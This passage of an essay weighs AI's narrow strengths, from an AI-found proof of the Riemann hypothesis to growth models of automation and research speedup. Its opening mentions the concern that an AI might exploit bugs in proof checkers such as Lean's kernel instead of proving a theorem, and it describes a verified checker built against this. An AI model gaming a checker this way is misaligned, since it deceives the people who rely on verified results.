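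*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and that programmers then found a run of bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. People worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one do so unasked. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The checker was ready just in time for the Riemann proof, which it accepted.

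It is hard to say whether people would have found a proof anyway. Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent nearly 12 years on the problem and hurriedly posted a 940-page manuscript on the day of Alpöge's announcement, but he says it is far from ready. Nobody would have written this particular proof by hand. Williams notes that its 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

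### Narrow strengths outside mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It changed structural biology even though it can't write an email or hold a conversation. In 2020, biologists tested it in a blind contest where teams predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind and its partners later put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

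AlphaFold also depended on a great deal of human work. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining one at a time by experiment, and the same kind of experiment showed that its predictions were good. Most of the predicted structures in its database have not been tested this way. AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score, which biologists can use to see where to be careful, but a high score doesn't prove that the prediction is correct.

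Weather forecasting is further from Coey's ideal case. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day is valuable to a city that has to evacuate. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, up to September 6, the model had also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official storm track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days.

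However, the model has to succeed repeatedly, because one good forecast is of no use for the next storm. This example shows that a narrow strength can be enough, but not that a single success can. The narrowness is harmless because forecasters at the center use several models, decide what to tell the public, and find out within days how accurate each model was.

### How much of science can check its answers cheaply

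Lean can check a proof because the theorem has an exact statement and each step follows fixed rules. Much of computer science can also be checked, since programmers can time an algorithm and test its output. Few other fields have such checks, and in sciences limited by experiments, testing an idea can take far more work than coming up with it. Coey lists a new drug beside a correct proof as an example of something easy to verify, but this seems too optimistic. Finding out whether a drug works takes years of trials, and a promising molecule is worth little until then.

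AlphaFold suggests a less demanding condition than having a cheap test for every prediction. Biologists needed a trustworthy test on a sample of proteins, and the other proteins had to be similar enough to the sample that biologists could rely on the untested predictions. The argument therefore extends to fields with large collections of reliable measurements, though some errors will go undetected.

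AI can also make checking easier. Until recently, translating a long proof into Lean was so laborious that mathematicians rarely did it. Now models write these translations, OpenAI is adding more of them to its October release, and the Riemann proof appeared in Lean before anyone had a readable version. The share of mathematics that can be checked easily is therefore growing quickly. This doesn't help with questions that nobody can state precisely, such as which of two theories better explains a historical event.

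### Who chooses the problems

Critics can point out that AI has mostly answered questions that people asked. Mathematicians took a long time to find conjectures that are both deep and precise enough to prove, and AI inherited a large stock of them, along with existing methods. After OpenAI's model disproved another famous conjecture in May, the mathematician Tim Gowers observed that it had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", although he thought no human should get credit for the solution.

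The stock of open problems need not run out, because solved problems lead to new ones. Other researchers have already built on the quasi-Riemann result, and four more papers in OpenAI's release cite it. It is less clear whether AI can pick good new questions. Leech and colleagues mention AI systems' ranking of the 500 most important open problems, 90 of which the October papers appear to solve, but ranking known problems is easier than inventing one that turns out to matter.

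Selection is also a problem. When a model tries 4,000 problems and solves 6%, the solved ones are those that happened to suit it. A list of its successes is therefore a poor guide to its general ability, though this doesn't count against the theorems themselves. The Riemann hypothesis is less affected by this problem than the October results are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

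Forecasters had also expected the problem to be hard. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a solution was in the 2040s as late as July and still 2035 a week before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had guessed about 2050 a month earlier, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). These forecasts rule out the suspicion that AI solves only problems that were easy all along, but they don't show how far skill at mathematics carries over to other fields.

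### What a theorem is worth

These results have so far had almost no economic value. Leech and colleagues rate the practical use of the quasi-Riemann theorem as "none". In principle, the theorem improves some algorithms. For example, a standard test for whether a large number is prime relies on random choices and has a tiny chance of error, and the theorem makes a version without randomness possible. But the random version is already fast, and its errors are too rare to matter in practice.

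The same reasoning applies to the full hypothesis. Mathematicians had believed it for generations and had proved many theorems that assume it, so anyone with a practical use for it could already act as if it were true. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority of consequences" of the hypothesis in a sense follow from the weaker October result. Despite its fame, the full proof may therefore have changed less, even within mathematics, than the October result did six weeks earlier.

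Theorems can become valuable long after they are proved. Leonhard Euler published a result about remainders in 1763, and it had no commercial use until 1977, when three computer scientists used it to build the RSA encryption system, which banks and online shops came to depend on. Nobody could have predicted that Euler's theorem would be the one to become so useful, which is a reason to want many theorems and to judge them by the few that succeed.

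This is a fair defense of mathematics as an investment, but returns that take two centuries can't support a claim that AI will raise growth by 2035. Delays may be much shorter now, especially for algorithms, since a faster method can go into use the week someone finds it. Still, the argument from best capabilities applies most clearly to pure mathematics, where a success brings the smallest economic return. These proofs are weak evidence about growth, and they matter more for what they suggest about AI's abilities elsewhere than for the theorems themselves.

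### Proof without understanding

Mathematicians have reacted very differently to the two Riemann results. The October proof is 199 pages long, and number theorists had worked through it within two weeks. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It contained no new concepts, though experts had expected such a proof to need them.

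Nobody can yet say the same of the November proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and stopped after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". His short note didn't help much. One expert told Quanta Magazine that it reads as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code is the only reason to take it seriously.

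Claude could find the proof but could not explain it, and here that weakness makes its ability to find proofs less valuable. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must give people insight and be something they can share and follow. By their definition, Alpöge's code isn't a proof.

That goes too far as a claim about the word. The code establishes that the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can build on it with complete confidence, so one success is enough if the purpose of mathematics is to collect truths. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that many mathematicians want human understanding. For that, someone also has to find the ideas in the proof, simplify them and teach them, and progress depends on how fast people can do this.

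Supporters of the AI proofs can reply that a proof stays valid while people study it. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively, perhaps very soon, and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major AI results. The October proof shows that such work can go quickly. But the Lean code of the November proof is about two thousand times as long, assuming about 40 lines to a page, so the October proof is a poor guide to how long the next explanation will take.

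A delay also matters more when results arrive in the hundreds. David Holmes co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, in which thousands of mathematicians set out principles for using AI. He told Quanta that an author has traditionally had the idea, written the text, taken responsibility for it and answered questions about it. AI is now very good at coming up with the ideas, but there is no guarantee that anyone will answer questions about the text. Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, asks contributors to state how much of their own submission they understand.

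### The effect on young mathematicians

AI can change who wants to be a mathematician without doing everything a mathematician does. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) began as a small survey that three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, planned for their own department. It spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions responded. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release, and all before the Riemann proof.

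Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 76.3% expect academic posts to be harder to get. DeepTech reports that a similar share, over three-quarters, are less motivated, and the two outlets may be describing the same answer differently. More than half of those who use AI for research don't like doing so, yet over 60% pay for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, largely because they fear falling behind colleagues who have it.

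The survey can't show how many people will leave, because people chose whether to answer and those who were upset had more reason to. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reproduces part of the main question, which is about a change in probability, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has given up. The survey does show that AI's strongest capability affected people's plans well before AI could teach a class, supervise a student or explain its own longest proof.

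If many of them do leave, mathematics will have fewer people to choose problems and make sense of the answers. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) rejects the view that society should give its resources for mathematics to whoever or whatever is best at producing truths. He regards mathematics as a human practice by definition, and argues that people can't achieve any of its goals unless many of them have the chance to study it. Whether or not one accepts this definition, a department that stopped training mathematicians because AI proves theorems better would lose the people who could explain what the theorems mean.

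## Economic growth when every task is needed

An economy depends on thousands of different tasks every day, whereas a famous theorem only has to be proved once. Many economists expect AI to raise growth slowly even if it becomes extraordinarily good at some kinds of work, because the other kinds will limit total output.

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give the most detailed version of this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950, then use the estimates to simulate the future. They revised the paper several times during 2026, and the figures below come from the March 29 version unless another date is given.

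### How the model works

Jones and Tonetti start with the way tasks combine. They use a continuous range of tasks, but the idea is the same for a list of n:

Y = Z × [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and αᵢ is that task's importance. Z is everything else that raises output, such as better product quality. The formula is a weighted generalised mean. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity σ at 0.3, which makes θ about −2.3 and puts the result between the harmonic mean and the minimum.

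People or machines can do each task:

Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labor that go into the task, and mᵢ and hᵢ are how much a unit of each produces. The plus sign means a machine can fully replace a person within a task, even though one task can't replace another.

Firms use a worker or a machine for a task, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk earns $40 an hour and processes ten forms an hour, so each form costs $4. A machine that costs $20 an hour and processes four forms an hour is more expensive, at $5 per form. At five forms an hour the machine matches the clerk's cost, and above that the firm switches to the machine.

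The switch itself saves nothing, because it happens at the point where the costs are equal. The firm gains later, since the machine keeps getting faster while the clerk would have improved very little. Jones and Tonetti show that the same is true of a whole economy if automation proceeds smoothly. Growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, then comes to

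productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the growth that comes from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it was at most −0.1% a year for private US business between 1950 and 2023. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and capital received 35% of income on average. Multiplying 3.6 by 0.35 and subtracting 0.1 gives about 1.2% a year, which was the actual rate of productivity growth. On these estimates, nearly all of the growth came from machines getting better at tasks they had already taken over.

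### Making some tasks infinitely productive

The model gives a simple formula for the most that a narrow strength can add. It covers the case where AI becomes infinitely productive at a first group of tasks while a second group, containing all the rest, stays as it is. The sum inside the brackets has one part for each group, and in a competitive market each part equals that group's share of total spending. If the first group's share is s, the second group's part is 1 − s.

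With σ below 1, the exponent on each task's output is negative, so the first group's part shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit. Only 1 − s of the original sum remains. Turning the sum back into output gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which accounts for about 2% of GDP, and to cognitive labor. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labor, and they suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. They also consider a distant future in which machines do all but 5% of tasks. The table shows output in each case as a multiple of its original level. The last row is calculated as if every task had an equal share of costs.

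| Tasks made infinitely productive | s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labor | 1/3 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, infinitely good software would make the country less than 1% richer. Infinitely good cognitive work of every kind would make it 19% richer, about as much as nine years of ordinary growth. (The paper's text rounds this down to 18%.) Output would double only if AI were infinitely productive at tasks that make up 80% of costs.

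A much better AI may also raise output only slightly more than a moderately good one. If the output of all cognitive tasks doubled and nothing else changed, total output would rise by 14%. If the output of those tasks became infinite, total output would rise by only about five more percentage points. This is an argument against judging AI's economic importance by its best capabilities.

However, the formula keeps the output of the other tasks fixed, as if the people whose work AI takes over produced nothing elsewhere. If all the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labor on those tasks would double and total output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. In the 95% example, moving all the freed inputs to the last 5% of tasks would multiply output by 72 instead of 3.6.

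These are upper limits, since few programmers would be equally good electricians and some would retire. But the direction is right, and Jones and Tonetti's full model lets labor concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. The 19% is better read as the gain before anyone changes jobs.

### How sure economists are about σ

The columns of the table differ from each other much more than most economic forecasts do. At σ = 1, the formula gives an infinite gain from infinite software, however small software's share of costs is. Jones and Tonetti take this as a reason to think σ must be below 1, since software alone can't feed people.

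They base the value of σ on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital. A review of many such studies put the average elasticity at 0.3, and two more recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. All of these should overstate σ, because firms in the data could also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, whereas σ describes substitution between tasks when the division of tasks between people and machines is fixed.

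That makes 0.3 a reasonable choice, but the evidence is indirect. The studies measure substitution between capital and labor, while the example of cognitive labor depends on how well physical and cognitive work can substitute for each other. The true σ could also differ between industries.

Accounts of Jones's later work can be confusing for the same reason. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), which also appeared in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, makes a similar argument for general readers. The journal's managing editor reports on his blog, Conversable Economist, that output in the essay's example would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which he puts at 50% of economic inputs. In the March paper, the 19% increase corresponds to a cost share of one-third.

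Both can be right only if σ changed. A cost share of one-half gives 35% at σ = 0.3 and 19% at σ = 0.2. The lower σ is plausible because the blogger Bayesian Investor reports an elasticity of 0.2 from a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The essay also has a simpler illustration with σ = 0.5, which appears in the Chinese translation by 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*. Output there rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so it doubles when s is half of all inputs. The 19% figure should therefore be quoted with its cost share and σ.

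The translation includes Jones's disclosure that Anthropic approached him about a job after the essay had reached the proof stage. He has been a paid employee there since June 30, 2026. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* confirms that he is on leave from Stanford to work at The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. An AI company has little obvious reason to promote the idea that free software would add 2% to GDP, and the main results predate the job. Readers may want to keep his employment there in mind when reading his later work.

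### Baumol's cost disease

A task can become less important to growth because it improves so much. As it does, spending shifts toward sectors that improve slowly, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Baumol's example was a string quartet, which takes as many people and minutes to perform as it did in 1800. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or they would leave, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

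Suppose people spend half their money on computing and half on care, and computing then becomes ten times cheaper relative to care. With σ = 0.3, the amount of computing they buy relative to care only about doubles. Spending on computing therefore falls to a fifth of spending on care, or about a sixth of the total.

Total productivity growth is roughly the average of productivity growth in each activity, weighted by spending. In this example, computing's weight has fallen from one-half to one-sixth, so the next tenfold improvement in computing will raise total productivity much less. If nothing else changed, total growth would slow until it matched productivity growth in care.

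AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* reports that business investment in computer equipment and software has peaked at about 4% of GDP, although computers are now part of nearly everything people do. Households spend many times more on housing, transport, health care or even restaurant meals than on computers and software.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's idea to AI. They wrote that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." In their model, machines can eventually take over nearly all tasks while growth stays steady and capital's share of income stays well below 100%.

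Two opposite effects produce this result. Capital's share of income rises as machines take over more tasks, but it falls as the tasks machines already do become cheaper. If the effects balance, an economy can automate for centuries without a visible break in its growth. Aghion and colleagues also found that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, so their argument for steady growth depends on people still doing some essential work.

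### Computers and 150 years of steady growth

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived during that time, but none changed the rate for long. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s but, as Jones points out, its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

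This is good evidence that an enormous improvement in one kind of task need not transform an economy, but it is weaker evidence about σ. If σ were 1 and computing had a constant 4% share of income, a 100-million-fold improvement in computing would only about double output. Income per person more than doubled over fifty years, so steady growth alone can't rule out σ = 1.

Steady growth also doesn't show that the inventions did little. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them, because the easy improvements to each technology eventually run out. If so, electricity was enormously important even though it left the growth rate at 2%. AI could be the next technology that keeps growth going, which would make it transformative in one sense without visibly changing the trend in GDP.

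The share of income that goes to computers is better evidence. If σ were 1, this share would stay constant as computers improved, and if σ were above 1, it would rise. Computers have become far more powerful, and Jones and Tonetti find that their share of private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0%.

The fall in the share is consistent with σ below 1, but it doesn't give an exact value because the share also depends on how many new tasks firms give to computers. The rise in the late 1990s makes sense if firms were giving computers new work faster than prices fell. If firms move a large amount of cognitive work to AI, the share could rise again without any change in σ.

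### Freezing automation in 1950

If improving machines at their old tasks adds less and less, past growth must have come largely from giving them new ones. Jones and Tonetti test this by imagining that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In their calculation, machines and people keep improving at their historical rates, but machines can do only the tasks they already did that year.

This would have removed 87% of the productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have become so cheap at the tasks they already did that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of reaching 42%. Their rapid progress would have had almost no weight in total productivity growth.

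The number depends on when the freeze begins. For the industries that Jones and Tonetti freeze in 1987, the loss ranges from 20% of productivity growth in computer manufacturing to 57% in car manufacturing. It is 28% in agriculture, which they freeze in 1950. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. The share is zero if one counts only the moment when a firm switches from a person to a machine. These differences come mostly from definitions.

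The result gives some support to both sides of the argument about jaggedness. Improving machines at what they already did well would have added very little to growth, as people who stress weaknesses would expect. But most of the growth came from machines becoming able to do more tasks, even though they still couldn't do many others. An AI can therefore add a great deal to growth by becoming adequate at more tasks, long before it can do everything.

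#### Asking ChatGPT how much work machines do

No official statistics record what share of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti turned to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that existed before 1950 and that people could in principle do. For cars, a task might be assembling the engine or fitting the windshield.

They then asked it to estimate how far the industry had automated each task in years about a decade apart, and averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

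This could go wrong because a language model may have little information about how a typical factory painted its cars in 1957, and because the answer also depends on how finely the model divides the work. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times.

Halving the estimated rate of automation almost completely changes the historical conclusion. The minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The baseline could then be as high as 1.1%, which would explain nearly all of the 1.2% productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti don't report how much growth a freeze would eliminate in this case. Changing σ matters less, since the loss is still at least 57% when σ is 0.1.

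Another assumption is that firms tend to automate tasks on which labor costs are high. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption seems plausible for the past, but until someone measures automation in another way, the 87% is best treated as an illustration of the mechanism. The formula for infinite productivity doesn't depend on ChatGPT's estimates.

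### Simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. More output pays for more research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Firms then automate more tasks in both research and production, and output rises again. Growth speeds up because of this feedback, although the tasks that people still do slow it down.

They consider two rates of progress. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

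Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe anything real. The fast simulation also starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates aren't forecasts. But it does show that growth can explode even with σ still at 0.3, if machines take over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

The numbers have moved with each version:

- **January 15, version 0.3.** Continuing the historical pattern raised income by 4% above trend by 2040 and by 19% by 2060. Growth eventually reached at least 5% a year in every scenario.
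- **March 29, version 0.4.** The gain by 2060 fell to 13%. This is the version with the figures above.
- **May 1, slides for a talk.** Jones showed a gain of about 15% at the corresponding point. In the fast scenario, which he now called "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reached 13% by 2040 instead of just under 10%.

These revisions are small compared with the difference between the two scenarios. Jones expects the future to lie somewhere between them. He believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that harm from AI could come sooner than the large economic gains.

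#### What happens to the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti leave open whether machines will ever be able to do everything. They suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

If machines never take over a small share of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, estimated at 0.5% a year. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. A third possibility is that the human share of tasks keeps shrinking toward zero but never reaches it. If AI continues the historical pattern, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so whether the last 3% of tasks can be automated matters a great deal eventually but hardly at all to anyone now working. In the fast scenario, it matters before 2060.

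In the case where the human share shrinks forever, Jones and Tonetti derive a number, Φ, that determines whether growth explodes. In terms of the data, it is roughly

Φ = [human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / growth of total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. Φ is about 0.98 if the rate of human improvement is 0.5%, the automation rate is 1.7% and total output grows at 3%. With the computer industry's automation rate of 4%, Φ is about 2.

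So private business is almost at the border. An automation rate above 1.75% would be enough for an eventual explosion, and ChatGPT's estimate of the rate is 1.7%. If the true rate were half that estimate and the other numbers stayed the same, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth in income per person would be about 1.3% a year, compared with 19% in the model's full calibration, where Φ is 0.95. The economy would take a very long time to approach either growth rate, which is why the simulations for this century are more stable than those for the distant future.

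Jones and Tonetti cite several other works that take the possibility of explosive growth seriously, including Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek's *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025). Both groups accept that fast enough automation can overcome the bottlenecks, so they disagree partly about speed.

#### Acemoglu's lower estimate

Acemoglu projects a gain of 0.71% over ten years, which Jones and Tonetti give as less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The ten-year gain is smaller than the 0.9% that infinite software alone would add at σ = 0.3.

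He reaches this number by expecting AI to take over only a small part of the economy's work in that time, not by assuming very strong bottlenecks. Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. A faster spread of capable AI agents would be direct evidence against Acemoglu's estimate, but it wouldn't affect the formula for infinite productivity.

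### Why AI might not follow the historical pattern

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. Coey thinks the model is a very reasonable way to study past automation but is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to be different. Coey suggests several changes to it.

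One change to the simulation would be to let researchers aim at bottlenecks. In the simulation, all ideas go into a single stock that improves machines at every task, but real companies would invest where a solution is worth the most. If care work becomes the scarce task, for example, whoever builds a good care robot will make a lot of money.

Companies have had this incentive for 150 years, though, and the historical rate of automation already includes their efforts. Many tasks stayed with people despite those efforts because they were hard to automate. For the objection to change the forecast much, AI has to make such targeted research more productive. That may well be true, but data that mostly end by 2023 couldn't show it.

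Coey also proposes counting digital workers separately from other machines. The equation for a task would become

Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ + dᵢDᵢ

where Dᵢ is the number of digital workers on the task and dᵢ is how much each produces. Jones and Tonetti treat AI agents as part of capital, which grows at the pace of investment in general. But a company can copy a trained AI far more quickly than it can build a factory, provided it has the chips. A separate stock of digital workers could therefore grow much faster than K and make up for the slow growth of the human workforce.

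This would speed up growth wherever dᵢ is above zero, but adding copies doesn't help where dᵢ is zero. For example, a billion digital workers who can't rewire a house would leave electricians as scarce as before. The change to the model matters most if digital workers can do nearly every essential task, perhaps by controlling robots, so its effect still depends on what AI can't do.

Another objection is that the model's parameters may not stay constant. Coey applies this to research, where AI could help scientists find and combine earlier results and choose better experiments. σ could also rise if AI made it easier for firms to redesign products so that they need less of a scarce task, as when a furniture company lets customers assemble the furniture themselves.

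A moderate increase in σ, from 0.3 to 0.5, would change the long-run answer. With the other inputs unchanged, Φ would rise from about 1 to 1.3, and even the historical rate of automation would eventually lead to an explosion. But computers have already prompted a great deal of redesign, and their share of income still fell. I would need to see that share rise for some years before concluding that σ had changed, and even then the rise could mean only that computers were doing more tasks.

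Coey's last suggestion is about people and machines working together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a computer can take over a task but never makes a person better at the tasks they still do. Yet an electrician who shows an AI a photograph of a fuse box may finish the rewiring sooner. The model could stay as it is if this counted as two tasks, diagnosis for the machine and wiring for the person. But then the list of tasks would have to become finer whenever people found a new way to use AI, and ChatGPT's estimate of how many tasks machines do would be harder to interpret.

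A related limit is the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks, so a satellite-guided tractor is a better way to till the soil. They say a version with entirely new products gives many of the same predictions, but they leave a full treatment for later.

### If robots can do the physical work

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects faster growth. In July 2026, the blogger wrote that growth should reach at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because they expect robots to be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030.

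On this view σ hardly matters. It determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back output, so it has no effect once people no longer do any task that growth depends on. Bayesian Investor argues that the long historical record is a poor guide because AI systems began to transfer what they learn from one task to another only about a decade ago. Earlier machines had to be designed for one task at a time, which explains why the last tasks took so long to automate.

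Most of the disagreement is then about robots. The post's evidence comes largely from cognitive work, such as the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and Bayesian Investor extends the trend to physical work. That step is uncertain because software can spread to millions of computers in a day, whereas someone has to build each robot, and a robot's mistakes can do more damage, such as when it drops a patient. If general-purpose robots do arrive by 2030, however, Jones and Tonetti's own equations imply much faster growth than their slower scenario.

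Even then some bottlenecks would remain. Bayesian Investor expects energy, rather than human labor, to limit growth after 2030. Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources, which AI can't create, and the slow pace of organizational and political change. These could limit growth once output is much higher than it is today, even if AI were at least as good as people at everything.

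## How much very capable AI can speed up research

Long-run growth depends on research, which is also a bundle of interdependent tasks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much faster research would go if intelligence were no longer scarce. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes. Hiring more pilots doesn't help much, so economists would say that the marginal returns to pilots are low. Amodei suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

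Amodei has in mind an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. The models of late 2026 fit part of this description, since they can prove famous open theorems. He lists five things that would still limit such an AI:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
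- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People set limits, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws can't be broken.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, an AI could get around many of them, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is fair, but developing a way around a bottleneck could take years, and research would be delayed in the meantime.

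### What the speed of research depends on

Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) turned Amodei's question into a formula. In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget and a list of research tasks tries to make as much progress per dollar as possible. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how good it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, measured by θ. The model's machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.

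At θ = −1, where progress follows the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, the formula simplifies to

progress per dollar ∝ 1 / [γ√cₘ + (1 − γ)√cₕ]²

Here γ is the automation share, cₘ is the cost of a unit of machine work, and cₕ is the cost of a unit of human work. Suppose machines do half of the tasks at a quarter of the human cost. If cₕ is 1, the sum in the brackets is 0.25 for the machine tasks plus 0.5 for the human tasks. Each part's share of the sum is also its share of the budget, so one-third of the money goes to machines and two-thirds to people. This agrees with US and OECD figures, in which labor accounts for about two-thirds of research spending.

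If AI makes machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, their part of the sum falls to zero, the total falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and progress becomes (0.75/0.5)² = 2.25 times as fast. Machines that were ten times as productive would make progress 1.68 times as fast, and a hundredfold improvement would make it 2.04 times as fast. In this model, the marginal returns to intelligence therefore fall quickly if AI only gets better at what machines already do.

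Even a 2.25-fold speedup is probably too high an estimate, because the non-labor third of research spending also pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the current machine tasks and the rest stay as they are, progress is only 1.44 times as fast, even if AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it does.

### Taking over the researchers' tasks

AI can raise the ceiling much further by taking over work that people do now. At θ = −1, the ceiling is 1/s², where s is the share of the original budget spent on tasks AI doesn't do.

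| Tasks at which AI is infinitely productive | Budget share of the other tasks | Ceiling on the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

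Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly matching the jump in growth during the Industrial Revolution. The table shows that AI must do slightly more than half of the human tasks to reach this speed, however capable it is. Past that threshold, AI that does more of the tasks can be much less capable. If it does 60% of them, it needs to make machines about 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80%, about ten times is enough.

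So a model that is adequate at most research tasks can speed up a field more than one that excels at a few. But breadth alone isn't enough. If machines took over every human task but remained only four times as cost-effective as people, progress would again be 2.25 times as fast.

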